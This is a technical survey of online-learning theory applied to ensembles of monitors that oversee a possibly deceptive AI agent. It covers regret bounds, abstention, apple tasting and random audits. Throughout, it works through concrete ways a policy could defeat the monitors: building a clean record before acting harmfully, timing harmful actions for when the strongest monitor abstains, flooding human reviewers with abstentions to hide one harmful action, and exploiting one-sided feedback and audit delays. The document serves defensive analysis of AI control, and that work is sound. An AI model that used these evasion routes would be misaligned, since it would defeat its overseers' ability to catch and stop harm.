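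The second term is what the total loss would have been if the operator had followed monitor y from the start and the policy had reacted to that. Ordinary regret instead uses f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y), which changes only the current choice and keeps the actual history. The two measures agree against an oblivious adversary.

Arora and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for every rule there is an adaptive adversary that makes the rule's policy regret grow in proportion to T. Let y be a choice that the rule makes in the first round with probability p > 0. The adversary sets the first loss to 0. From the second round on, the loss is 1 if the first choice was y and 0 if it was not, whatever the rule does later. The rule's expected total loss is p(T − 1), but making any other choice in every round would have given a total loss of 0. The policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1). The ordinary regret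 is 0, since in each round every choice has the same loss.

A monitoring version needs only a policy whose later actions all depend on whether its first action was allowed. Suppose the first action is harmless, but only eight of the 16 monitors classify it as harmless and the other eight classify it as harmful, so Hedge allows it with probability 1/2. If the ensemble allows it, the policy then proposes only harmful actions that all 16 monitors misclassify as harmless. If the ensemble blocks it, the policy then proposes only harmless actions, which all 16 classify correctly.

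The ensemble's expected loss is 500,000. An operator who had followed one of the eight blocking monitors from the start would have lost only 1, for the false block in the first round, so the policy regret is 499,999. The expected ordinary regret is 0.5, far below the limit of 1,177. After the first round, Hedge cuts the weights of the eight monitors that wrongly called the action harmful, although following any of them would have prevented 999,999 harmful actions.

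Always blocking the first action would not solve the problem, because a different policy might become harmful only after being blocked. The two kinds of policy cannot be told apart before the ensemble's first decision, and the ensemble makes that decision only once.

An adversary can also do lasting damage without a single trigger. Arora and colleagues describe one that copies the calculations of EXP3, a variant of Hedge for cases where only the chosen option's loss is visible. The adversary sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 will choose it. EXP3 drifts towards choosing uniformly, so with 16 options it loses about 1/16 per round, or about 62,500 over a million rounds. Using any one option throughout would have led to a total loss that grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

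Policy regret still measures the ensemble's performance only relative to that of its monitors. If a policy proposes the same undetectable harmful actions whatever the ensemble decides, policy regret is zero, because following any one monitor from the start would have gone equally badly.

### Opponents with short memories

Arora and colleagues get a positive result by limiting what the adversary can remember. An adversary has memory m if the loss in each round depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. An oblivious adversary has memory 0.

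Their method divides the million rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each batch, an ordinary learning rule picks one monitor, and the ensemble follows that monitor until the batch ends. The learning rule then receives the batch's average loss as if it were the loss from a single round.

After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the monitor now in charge. It therefore behaves exactly as it would if the operator had followed that monitor from the beginning. Only the first m rounds of each batch can differ, and they can add at most m to the loss. If the learning rule has an ordinary regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, this gives

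policy regret ≤ τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The last term covers an incomplete final batch. Longer batches shrink the middle term but leave the rule with fewer batches to learn from. If R(J) grows as √J, the best τ grows as T^(1/3) and the bound grows as T^(2/3). For a million actions, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

The constants make this much worse. With EXP3 as the learning rule and k monitors, the bound is (m + 1)(7k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3), plus smaller terms. For 16 monitors and batches of about 15 actions, this is about 67,700 × (m + 1), or roughly 135,000 for a memory of one action and more than a million for a memory of 14. An operator who knows m can choose a better batch length τ, which reduces the bound to about 128,000 times the cube root of m. That still exceeds a million once m passes about 475, and the hundred agents in the first section would propose 475 actions in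 48 seconds.

An operator who learns the truth about every action can score all 16 monitors on it, whereas EXP3 uses only the chosen monitor's score. The other scores are of limited help because they do not reveal which actions the policy would have proposed under a different monitor. In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) use this difficulty to prove a lower bound on policy regret of order T^(2/3), however the player chooses. Their adversary has a memory of two rounds and gives every option the same loss in the current round, based on the player's two previous choices. The player therefore sees all the current losses but learns nothing by comparing them.

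Their proof lets losses drift outside any fixed range. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) keeps losses within a fixed range, in a game where the player sees only the chosen option's loss and each switch to another option adds 1 to the player's total loss. One option is better than the rest by a tiny fixed amount, while the losses of all the options rise and fall together randomly. A player who stays with one option cannot tell whether a low loss comes from the option or from the shared movement, so finding the best option takes many switches. If the gap is about T^(−1/3), the player's total loss grows by about T^(2/3) either way, from switching if the player finds the best option and from choosing worse options if not.

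This determines the growth rate up to logarithmic factors, but the lower bound is weak for the running example. With 16 options and a million rounds, Dekel and colleagues prove a minimum regret of only about 13.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the lowest achievable policy regret grows as follows, with the values for a million rounds in brackets:

| Opponent | Losses of all options visible | Only the chosen option's loss visible |
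|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T (1,000) | √T (1,000) |
| Oblivious, with a cost for each switch | √T (1,000) | T^(2/3) (10,000) |
| Memory of two or more rounds | T^(2/3) (10,000) | T^(2/3) (10,000) |
| Unlimited memory | T (1,000,000) | T (1,000,000) |

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) has since found the exact rate, up to constants, for the case with switching costs and only the chosen loss visible. It is lower than T^(2/3) by a logarithmic factor, which is about 5 for 16 options and a million rounds. Keeping one option throughout each batch is slightly inefficient, so Gan's algorithm switches at random moments within a batch and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch, when a comparison is most informative. The proof assumes an adversary that is oblivious apart from the switching cost, so it does not improve the bound for a policy that reacts to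 its monitors.

### Does a policy that keeps records have a short memory?

The adversary in the impossibility theorem only has to remember whether its first action was allowed. An AI agent that can write to a file or read its own logs can remember that indefinitely. The environment can also store this information. If the ensemble allows a faulty change to a shared program, the change can cause losses long after the policy has lost all record of making it.

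Liu and colleagues show that low regret can be impossible against opponents whose strategy depends only on the last m rounds, including their own recent moves, even when m = 1. Such an opponent can carry old information forward because each of its moves can repeat what the previous one recorded. Their comparator is stronger than Arora and colleagues' because it may react to the history. Arora and colleagues exclude this problem by definition, since they require the loss to depend only on the ensemble's last m choices. An AI policy with a limited context window does not necessarily meet that requirement, because information about older decisions may survive elsewhere and affect later losses.

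Liu and colleagues prove that low regret is possible only if the opponent's memory is imperfect, and they propose assuming that it fades exponentially. If two histories share their last L rounds, the opponent's probability of making any given move differs between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 0.9 and 50 shared rounds, the two probabilities differ by less than half a percent.

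This assumption is stronger than it looks because it also applies to histories that share no recent rounds. For γ = 0.9, a policy that proposes some harmful action with probability 1% after one history must propose it with probability at least 0.1% after every other history. The policy would then have a 95% chance of proposing that action at least once in a test of 3,000 actions. The assumption therefore excludes the case that worries an operator most, a policy that behaves perfectly until some event changes its behaviour.

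Other assumptions fit an AI policy no better. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (2022) allows old decisions to matter indefinitely, but only through a history that evolves by a fixed linear rule. This suits the control of physical systems, but there is no reason to expect a policy to respond to its monitors that way. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) studies self-interested opponents, but Liu and colleagues criticise it for assuming that opponents are insensitive to recent history. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still assumes an adversary that applies one fixed response rule to the learner's last m policies.

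An operator can make the assumption more nearly true by starting a fresh copy of the policy for each task and hiding earlier decisions from it. Whether this works depends on the whole system around the policy, since a single overlooked record of those decisions could make the impossibility theorem apply again.

### Steering towards sleeping monitors

When monitors may abstain, even a policy with a short memory can make a guarantee worthless. In the specialist game of Freund and colleagues, the adversary chooses which specialists abstain. A policy has some of this power whenever its actions affect which monitors abstain.

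Suppose monitor G is always right and completely certain when awake. The other 15 monitors are always awake and give every action a 1% probability of harm. The policy first proposes 1,000 harmless actions while G is awake. SBayes moves weight to G after each one, and after all 1,000, G has more than 99.9% of the weight. Over the remaining rounds, the policy proposes 10,000 harmful actions, all while G is asleep. G is awake for every other action.

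When G abstains, only the other 15 monitors determine the ensemble's prediction, although together they have less than 0.1% of the weight. The ensemble's predicted probability of harm is 1%, so a rule that blocks actions at a probability of 1/2 allows all 10,000 harmful actions.

The theorem is still true. If the comparator is G, its weight on the awake monitors, u(E), is 0 whenever G sleeps, so the 10,000 harmful actions add nothing to either side of the inequality. On the rounds when G is awake, the ensemble's log loss exceeds G's by at most 2.77. If the comparator is one of the other monitors, the harmful actions count in full, but that monitor did as badly on them as the ensemble did.

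A different benchmark would not help. When G abstains, even the best ordering of the monitors has to follow one of the other 15. Policy regret does not reveal the failure either, because G would also have abstained on those actions if the operator had followed it from the start.

Steering also makes average abstention rates misleading. G abstains in only 1% of the million rounds. If its abstentions were unrelated to harm, it would abstain on about 100 of the 10,000 harmful actions. Because the policy chooses when to act, G abstains on all of them. An operator who knows only that the best monitor judges 99% of actions therefore can't tell what share of the harmful ones it judges.

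In this example, the awake monitors hold less than 0.1% of the weight in exactly the rounds when the harm occurs. The ensemble's prediction doesn't reflect this, but the operator could track the awake monitors' total weight and trigger a fallback when it is low, such as stopping the action or asking a person.

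## When should the ensemble itself abstain, and what does that cost?

When one monitor abstains, the others still decide, but when the whole ensemble abstains, the fallback takes over. Abstaining as an ensemble can prevent an error, but it delays work or takes up someone's time. The theory is therefore about how many errors a given number of these abstentions can prevent.

### Sixteen monitors, one of them always right

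Suppose all 16 monitors judge every action, one of them is never wrong, and the operator learns the truth after every round, even when the ensemble abstains. The majority rule from the first section then makes at most 4 errors. A more cautious ensemble decides only when all the monitors with no errors so far agree. It never errs, because the perfect monitor is always among them. Each time it abstains, at least one of these monitors makes its first error. Only 15 monitors can err, so the ensemble abstains at most 15 times.

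*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies this kind of cautious learner. The learner may abstain only a limited number of times, and every answer it gives must be accurate, except for a small chance that the whole run fails. The paper's simplest example is the unanimity rule, which abstains at most N − 1 times with N monitors.

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) allows a few errors in exchange for fewer abstentions. With one error allowed, the ensemble follows the majority when the minority is small and abstains when it is large. Each abstention then eliminates many monitors, whichever side was right. If the ensemble follows the majority and errs, only the small minority is left, and the ensemble switches to the unanimity rule. With N monitors, this method needs about √(2N) abstentions. A general version that allows k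 errors needs at most (k + 1) N^(1/(k+1)). For 1,600 monitors, the limit falls from 1,599 abstentions with no errors to about 57 with one error and 35 with two.

For 16 monitors, the same reasoning gives the exact minimum for any rule without randomness:

| Errors allowed | Abstentions needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

Allowing one error avoids 11 abstentions, but that error may be a missed harm. In other cases, allowing one error can avoid far more abstentions. Suppose exactly one of a million possible commands is harmful, and the ensemble has one candidate rule for each command. If the ensemble allows everything until the first harm occurs, it makes one error. If it must never err, it may have to abstain 999,999 times, because any command it has not yet seen could be the harmful one.

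If the fallback always stops the action, the unanimity rule is the same as blocking whenever any monitor without errors objects, and its 15 abstentions are the 15 false blocks of the earlier rule that misses no harm. Abstaining differs from blocking only if the fallback can let harmless actions through.

Sayedi and colleagues get a better trade-off for one type of rule, which adapts naturally to monitors. Suppose an action is harmful exactly when at least one of an unknown group of reliable monitors raises an alarm. The ensemble blocks the action if a monitor already known to be reliable raises an alarm, and ignores alarms from monitors known to be unreliable. If exactly one untested monitor raises an alarm, the ensemble abstains, and finding out whether the action was harmful then shows whether that monitor is reliable. If two or more do, the ensemble blocks the action, and a false block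 reveals at least two unreliable monitors. With 16 monitors, the ensemble never allows a harmful action, makes at most 8 false blocks, and, if it makes M false blocks, abstains at most 16 − 2M times.

### When the best monitor is asleep

In the last section, the ensemble allowed 10,000 harmful actions because the perfect monitor G abstained and the other 15 classified them as harmless. Li and colleagues' rule for combining learners that may abstain prevents this. Under their rule, the ensemble abstains whenever any remaining monitor abstains or two of them disagree. It abstains on the first harmful action because G does, and then eliminates the other 15 monitors when the true label shows they were wrong. Only G remains, so from then on the ensemble abstains exactly when G does, and it allows none of the 10,000 harmful actions.

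This rule fails if G makes even one mistake, because G is then eliminated too. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) uses weights instead. The operator chooses a share κ, such as 1%. The ensemble abstains if the monitors that call the action harmful and those that call it harmless each have less than this share of the total weight, which means that nearly all the weight is on sleeping monitors. Otherwise it follows the side with more weight and then halves the weight of every monitor that was wrong. After each abstention it slightly increases the weights of the awake monitors, so that a monitor that is always asleep cannot make the ensemble abstain forever.

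If some monitor makes at most M errors while awake, then for every sequence of events

ensemble's errors ≤ 4(1 + ln N + M ln 2)/κ,

and the ensemble abstains on at most 8κT more rounds than that monitor. Unlike the specialist bounds, this limit includes errors made while the good monitor sleeps. With κ = 1% and a perfect monitor, the ensemble makes at most 1,509 errors in the million rounds and abstains at most 80,000 times more than that monitor. If the monitor makes 50 errors, the limit rises to about 15,400.

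The rule does much better than this in the example with G. It allows the first 11 harmful actions, by which point the other 15 monitors have lost almost all their weight. It then abstains on 9,986 of the remaining 9,989, so it allows 14 of the 10,000 in total. The improvement comes from treating G's abstentions as a reason for caution, and it depends on the fallback handling those 9,986 cases correctly.

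### Ordinary actions and inserted ones

So far the list of candidates has been short. Suppose instead that the truth follows a rule with an adjustable threshold, such as "transfers larger than x megabytes are harmful", so that there are infinitely many candidates. A policy can keep proposing transfers with sizes between the largest known to be harmless and the smallest known to be harmful, and the ensemble can do no better than guess whether each one is harmful. If it abstains instead, it may have to keep abstaining forever.

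Statistics avoids this problem by assuming that all the cases come from one source. *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction* (2016) describes the complete trade-off between errors and abstentions for an ensemble under that assumption, using some cases with known answers and many without. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, keep part of the assumption. In their model, each round goes as follows:

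1. An adversary decides whether to insert a case of its own. If it does not, the case is an independent draw from a fixed distribution of ordinary cases.
2. The learner sees the case, but not where it came from, and predicts or abstains.
3. The learner finds out the true answer, which always follows one fixed rule from a known class.

The adversary may insert any number of cases among the ordinary ones. Errors count on every case, but abstentions count only on the ordinary ones. In monitoring, the ordinary cases are the actions that normal work requires, and the inserted cases are actions the policy chooses for some other purpose.

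The results depend on the VC dimension d of the class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way (a "shattered" set). For the size threshold, d is 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two transfers harmful and the larger harmless. For weighted votes, which compare a weighted sum of 16 monitors' probabilities with a threshold, d is 17.

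Blanchard and colleagues prove the best result for a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary cases. The operator chooses a number β, and the learner then makes at most

d ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

errors and at most 2T/β counted abstentions on average. With β = T this is on the order of d log T errors and at most two counted abstentions. For weighted votes of 16 monitors and a million actions, the limit is 816 errors. The bound holds even against an adaptive adversary.

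In the size-threshold example, the proof measures the remaining uncertainty as 1 + βp, where p is the share of ordinary transfers that fall in the gap between the largest transfer known to be harmless and the smallest known to be harmful. When a transfer falls in this gap, the learner calculates what the measure would become if the transfer proved harmful and if it proved harmless. It abstains if both values are more than three quarters of the current one. Otherwise it predicts the answer that would leave the larger value, so each error cuts the measure by at least a quarter. The measure starts at no more than 1 + β and cannot fall below 1, so the learner makes at most 48 errors for a million actions.

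The learner abstains only when the gap contains less than 1/β of the ordinary transfers, here one in a million, because only an adversary is then likely to propose a transfer inside it. While the gap is larger, the learner guesses, because it learns a lot from a wrong guess.

For larger d, the measure becomes the shattering potential, which is the sum over k from 0 to d of β^k times the probability that the remaining rules shatter k fresh ordinary cases. The same three-quarters test then gives the general bound. In 2023, Goel and colleagues tracked one k at a time, which gave on the order of d² log T errors. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected inaccuracies in their proofs.

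### What if the operator does not know what is ordinary?

Knowing the distribution is a strong requirement. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the 2023 algorithm needs exact answers to any question about the distribution. Estimating those answers in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows as T to a power proportional to d, which is infeasible for d = 17.

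They also prove that not knowing the distribution makes the problem fundamentally harder, even when d is 1. Their adversary divides a million rounds into roughly 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the cases come from about 1,000 possibilities, exactly one of which has the answer "harmful", and the learner can't use its errors in one block to do better in later ones. Only one block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary cases, and the learner can't tell which. Each abstention therefore has about a one in 1,000 chance of counting, and each prediction has about a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong until the block's harmful case has appeared. Whatever the learner does, its errors and counted abstentions add up to on the order of √T, or 1,000.

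An estimate from past cases can't replace the true distribution, because the adversary can distort the estimate. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the adversary inserts many copies of one case. The copies add no information, but they make the share of unresolved cases in the history as small as the adversary likes. Their learner therefore adds up weights for the sets of past cases that are still unresolved, without dividing by the length of the history, so copies don't dilute the total. Against an oblivious adversary, the ordinary cases are equally likely to arrive in any order, so the latest one is unlikely to be among the few on which the learner would abstain.

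The result is on the order of T^a errors and d T^(1−a) counted abstentions, where the operator chooses a between 0 and 1. A matching lower bound shows that no learner can improve these growth rates for every class of dimension d. When errors and abstentions are balanced, both are on the order of √(dT). *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) had the previous best result, with a balanced rate of T^(3/4).

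The constants leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds. For d = 17 and a million actions, a simpler version of the algorithm has explicit upper bounds of about 14,100 errors and 48,300 counted abstentions, while the lower bound on their combined total is only about 4. An operator can therefore use these results as evidence of how errors and abstentions grow, but not to predict how many will occur in a million actions.

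Against an adaptive adversary, the argument about the order of arrival fails, because a different order of ordinary cases would lead to different insertions. Blanchard and colleagues get nearly the same growth in T by restricting the class so that fixing a limited number of answers cannot produce too many different sets of remaining rules. Weighted votes satisfy this condition. But with p monitors, the bounds contain a factor of p⁵ as well as powers of log T. For 16 monitors, p⁵ is 1,048,576, so the guarantee is useless over a million actions. It is still unknown whether every class with a finite VC dimension allows low error against adaptive adversaries.

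For monitoring, the model's main assumption is that one fixed rule in the class is always correct. With weighted votes, this means that some fixed weighted vote of the 16 monitors must classify every action correctly, including actions the policy chooses. If the policy finds a harmful action that gets the same 16 probabilities as a harmless one, no weighted vote can classify both correctly, and nothing prompts the learner to abstain.

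Noise in the answers can be easier to handle if it is random, and Heinzler proves guarantees for thresholds with such noise. But even the simplest case takes many abstentions. Assuming independent outcomes, the basic method of Li and colleagues abstains about 1,060 times to estimate, to within 5 percentage points and with 99% confidence, how often one kind of action is harmful.

The algorithms of Blanchard and colleagues are also slow, because computing the potential typically takes time exponential in d. Their guarantees do extend to the case where the truth stays hidden after an abstention, which the next section discusses.

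### Refusing in order to keep the error rate down

An operator who is unwilling to assume that any rule is perfect can instead use *SafePredict*, by Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues. The operator chooses a target error rate ε, and the method refuses some of an existing predictor's decisions so that the rest meet the target. It runs Hedge on two options, one that follows the predictor and one that always refuses and has a loss of exactly ε in every round. If the predictor's error rate is above ε, Hedge moves weight towards refusing.

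Over a million rounds, with equal starting weights and the best learning rate, the expected number of errors among accepted decisions is at most ε times the expected number accepted, plus about 833. This holds for any predictor and any sequence of events, as long as the adversary can't see the coin toss that decides whether to refuse. If the predictor's long-run error rate is below ε, the expected number of refusals stays finite however long the process runs.

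Like Hedge's bound, this one is weak when harm is rare. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful actions, calling everything harmless meets a target of 0.1%. Even with a much lower target, the extra 833 errors could include most of the harmful actions.

SafePredict also decides whether to refuse by looking only at the predictor's past record, not at the current action. A policy can exploit this by building up a good record first. Suppose the target error rate is 1% and the predictor has made 500,000 correct decisions. The basic algorithm then accepts decisions with a probability above one half until the predictor has made about 5,050 errors in a row. At that point the overall error rate is about 1%, so the guarantee holds even though the policy has just carried out thousands of harmful actions.

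### Stopping at the first disagreement

The methods described so far treat each action separately, but an AI agent's task is a sequence of actions, and stopping partway through may be enough to prevent harm. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a policy that learns from an expert's recorded tasks and then works in a new environment. The available recordings from the new environment show the situations the expert met but not what the expert did.

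The algorithm first finds all the candidate policies that match the expert's recorded actions. It picks one to act and a few others as validators. The acting policy stops as soon as any validator would take a different action. This is meant to stop it before it departs from what the expert would have done.

The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task or the number of candidates. Suppose 16 validators and one challenger are all drawn at random from the same set of candidates. By symmetry, the chance that the challenger disagrees with the working policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 17. By a standard result in game theory, there is therefore a way to choose validators that works against every challenger, including the expert, whose identity among the candidates is unknown. Checking every step separately would need a number of recordings that grows with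 the square of the task's length.

The algorithm rarely stops in the original environment. In the new environment, it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops, but there is no general limit on how often it stops there. In one version, the expert takes over when the algorithm stops and finishes the task, and the guarantee includes any loss caused by the situation the algorithm leaves behind.

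The working policy can be any candidate that matches the recordings, so in principle it could be deceptive. The operator would have to be able to work out what it would do in each recorded situation, and the recordings would have to include whatever triggers its harmful behaviour. If the trigger is so rare that the policy departs from the expert in only one task in 10,000, this construction needs more than 10,000 validators to catch it, as well as enough recordings to reveal the difference.

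### Who pays when a policy provokes abstentions?

The injection model doesn't count abstentions on inserted cases, and whether that is reasonable depends on the fallback. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer that guesses which way a program will branch so it can start work early. If it abstains, it waits for the answer, as it would have without guessing. Yu and Blanchard mention conservative default policies for content moderation and human review for medical diagnosis. When the fallback is a person, every abstention takes some of that person's time, whether the case was ordinary or the policy inserted it to cause trouble.

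An older model, due to Chow, gives every abstention a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a missed harm, 0.05 for a false block and 0.01 for a review. Allowing an action then has the lowest expected penalty if the probability of harm is below 1%, blocking does if it is above 80%, and review does in between. If the penalty for a review is more than about 0.048, review is never the best choice. These thresholds assume that the ensemble's probabilities are accurate, but a deceptive policy has an incentive to make them inaccurate.

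A fixed cost also leaves out the limit on how much one person can review. In the example with G, the policy causes 9,986 abstentions. One person would need 166 hours to review them at one minute each, but a hundred agents can propose all million actions in 28 hours. Keeping up would take about six people working without a break.

Suppose a single reviewer can check 480 actions a day, and the policy provokes 10,000 abstentions that day to hide one harmful action. If the reviewer picks cases at random and the operator allows the rest, the harmful action has about a 95% chance of getting through. If the operator blocks unreviewed actions instead, the policy can't get a harmful action through this way, but it can halt legitimate work. Blocking may still be worthwhile, although it puts the operator under pressure to make the ensemble abstain less.

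The theorems also assume that the fallback is always right when the ensemble abstains. If the reviewers wrongly approve 1% of the harmful actions they see, about 100 of the 9,986 get through, compared with the 14 that the ensemble allowed. The reviewers' error rate then matters more than the ensemble's, and it could rise with their workload. A later section discusses whether asking a person can prevent irreversible harm.

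Heinzler notes that the learner never finds out which cases were inserted, so it can't calculate its own abstention error, and the operator can't count only the abstentions on ordinary cases. But when the distribution of ordinary cases is known, a high total number of abstentions is evidence that some cases weren't ordinary. If all million actions were ordinary, the learner would abstain at most twice on average, so the chance of 100 or more abstentions would be at most 2%. The operator could pause the agents at the hundredth abstention and investigate. That would limit the reviewer's work to less than two hours before each pause, although a harmless change in the agents' normal work could also trigger a pause.

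## What if the truth is learned only when someone checks?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the operator eventually learns whether each action was harmful. In monitoring, the operator tends to learn this only for actions that the ensemble blocks. A blocked action leaves work unfinished, so somebody complains or a reviewer checks it, which exposes mistaken blocks. An allowed action runs, and if it copies a password to a place where nobody looks, the operator may never find out.

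One-sided feedback of this kind can keep a learning rule from updating. Once Hedge puts nearly all its weight on a monitor that labels everything harmless, the ensemble almost never blocks, so it gets almost no evidence that could shift that weight to other monitors.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this problem in 2000 under the name apple tasting. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a choice between tasting an apple and then discarding it, or shipping it to market untasted. Shipping a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both errors, but only tasting reveals whether an apple was rotten.

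The 2000 paper gives a way to convert any deterministic rule that was designed for full feedback. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate it with a short proof. Suppose that one candidate rule is always right, and that the original method makes at most M₊ false blocks and M₋ missed harms when it learns the truth every time. The converted ensemble blocks whenever the original method would. When the original method would allow an action, the ensemble still blocks it with probability √(M₋/T), just to look. It updates only after blocks. Its expected number of errors is then at most

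M₊ + 2√(T M₋).

When the original method would miss a harmful action, a random block catches it with probability √(M₋/T), so on average fewer than √(T/M₋) harmful actions get through for each miss the method learns about. It can learn about at most M₋ misses, so on average at most √(T M₋) harmful actions get through in total. The original method wrongly blocks at most M₊ harmless actions, and the random blocks stop up to √(T M₋) more on average.

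If one of 16 monitors is perfect, the majority rule makes at most 4 errors with full feedback, and all 4 could be missed harms. The conversion randomly blocks 0.2% of apparently harmless actions, and its bound is about 4,000 errors, half of them missed harms.

The earlier rule that blocks whenever SBayes gives a probability of at least 1/16 does much better, because it needs no random blocks. The operator learns the truth about every blocked action, and so discovers every false block. When the rule allows an action, the operator can treat all 16 monitors as having abstained, so SBayes leaves their weights unchanged. The SBayes theorem permits any pattern of abstentions, so the rule keeps its guarantee of no missed harms and at most 42 false blocks in the rounds that the perfect monitor judges.

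The operator can't tell when the assumption of a perfect monitor has failed. If that monitor misses a harm and the others don't flag the action strongly enough, the action runs, nobody examines it, and the miss is never recorded as an error.

### One harmful kind among many

Suppose exactly one kind of action is harmful, as with the million commands in the last section, but the number of kinds has no limit. Allowing everything until the first harm still leads to only one error with full feedback, but with one-sided feedback it never reveals the harmful kind. Blocking each new kind once would find it, but might require a false block in almost every round.

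Raman and colleagues analyse a compromise in which the ensemble counts how often it has allowed each kind of action. Over a million actions, it allows the first 1,000 of each kind and blocks the next one. The harmful kind gets through at most 1,000 times, and at most 1,000 kinds appear often enough to cause a false block. The general bound for T actions is 1 + 2√T errors, which is 2,001 in this example.

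No rule can keep its worst-case expected errors from growing on the order of √T here. An opponent can present 1,000 kinds in turn, each 1,000 times in a row. If the ensemble has at least an even chance of blocking a kind during its turn, the opponent makes that kind harmless, which adds at least half an expected error. If the ensemble will probably never block a kind, the opponent makes it harmful, and the ensemble misses at least 500 harms on average. Either way, the expected total is at least 500 errors.

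The same paper sorts all classes of candidate rules into three groups, according to whether the worst-case expected number of errors stays constant, grows as √T, or grows in proportion to T. It again assumes that one candidate is always right. With full feedback, only the first and last groups occur. A class has a constant bound if an opponent can force only a limited number of false blocks from an ensemble that blocks whenever any surviving candidate objects. Every finite set of candidates meets this condition, since each false block eliminates at least one candidate. Errors grow in proportion to T for classes such as the size threshold in the last section. They grow as √T for the remaining classes, including the one with a single harmful kind.

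The reverse class, in which exactly one kind of action is harmless, is easy. The ensemble can block everything until it finds the harmless kind, and it makes only one false block. One-sided feedback is therefore much less of a problem for an operator who starts by forbidding everything and then adds permitted actions to a list.

The order of the actions matters too. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that chooses which item from a fixed set to judge next. Suppose file transfers are waiting in a queue, and those above an unknown size are harmful. The ensemble can start with the largest and block each transfer until it finds a harmless one. All the smaller ones must then be harmless, so it makes one false block in total, whereas a policy that proposes transfers one at a time can force errors indefinitely. The paper finds that the number of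 errors can grow in four ways: constant, unbounded but at most logarithmic in the number of items, roughly the square root, and linear. The class with one harmful kind still has roughly square-root growth, so holding actions in a queue does little to help find a single unknown kind of harm.

### When every monitor errs

Raman and colleagues also adapt Hedge to one-sided feedback without assuming a perfect monitor. Their ensemble blocks an action with a probability close to the total weight of the monitors that classify it as harmful, but never below a small minimum, about 0.12% in the running example. After a block, it divides each observed loss by the probability of blocking, so that its loss estimates are right on average. For every sequence fixed in advance, its expected regret is at most 3√(T ln N), or about 5,000 for 16 monitors and a million actions. This is only about four times Hedge's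 bound with full feedback, which is 1,177.

Randomness is a weakness if the policy can predict it. Chase and Mehalel (2025), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, show that an ensemble doesn't need it. When one candidate is always right, a deterministic learner can learn every class that a randomised one can, and its bound is larger by a factor of only √(log T). The same bound holds against oblivious and adaptive opponents.

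When the best monitor errs, deterministic rules do much worse. An example in the style of Chase and Mehalel uses 11 monitors. Ten of them take turns labeling every action harmful for 100,000 rounds each, while the others label it harmless. The eleventh monitor labels every action harmless. Every action the ensemble blocks turns out to be harmless.

If the ensemble blocks more than 10,000 actions in every turn, it makes over 100,000 false blocks, while the eleventh monitor makes no errors. If it blocks 10,000 or fewer in some turn, an opponent who computed the ensemble's decisions beforehand can make all the allowed actions in that turn harmful. The ensemble then misses at least 90,000 harmful actions, although the monitor whose turn it was makes at most 10,000 errors. The ensemble receives the same feedback in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. With 16 monitors, the best of which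 makes 10,000 errors, the randomised rule's limit is about 15,000 errors.

### Random audits

Blocking actions at random interrupts legitimate work, so an operator may prefer to let actions run and audit a random sample. Each audit takes time or money and reveals whether the action was harmful.

Alon and colleagues show that regret depends on how much loss the ensemble incurs to learn the truth. In apple tasting, the ensemble learns the truth by blocking, which incurs no loss when the action is harmful. They compare this with a "revealing action", which shows the truth but always has a loss of 1. If this is the only source of feedback, the lowest achievable regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, or 10,000 instead of 1,000 for a million actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. If nothing the ensemble can do reveals the truth, regret grows in proportion to T.

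Paul Christiano's essay *Handling adversarial errors*, on Arbital, points out that when checks are rare, a guarantee about mistakes counts only the mistakes that someone checks. If a person checks 1% of decisions at random, an average of 99 bad decisions go unchecked before one is caught, so a limit of ten mistakes means about 1,000 bad decisions. If these checks are its only feedback, the majority rule's 4 errors become about 400.

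The same arithmetic gives a guarantee that needs no monitors and limits the amount of harm itself, which no regret bound does. If the operator audits 1% of allowed actions at random and halts the policy as soon as an audit finds harm, then on average at most 99 harmful actions go undetected before an audit catches one, and the chance that 299 or more do is below 5%. This holds however the policy adapts, as long as it can't predict the audits and the auditors always recognise harm.

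The limit assumes that audits return results immediately. The hundred agents in the running example propose 600 actions a minute, so if an audit takes one minute, a policy that has turned harmful can carry out up to 600 more actions before anyone stops it. If a single harmful action is enough, the policy has a 99% chance of succeeding.

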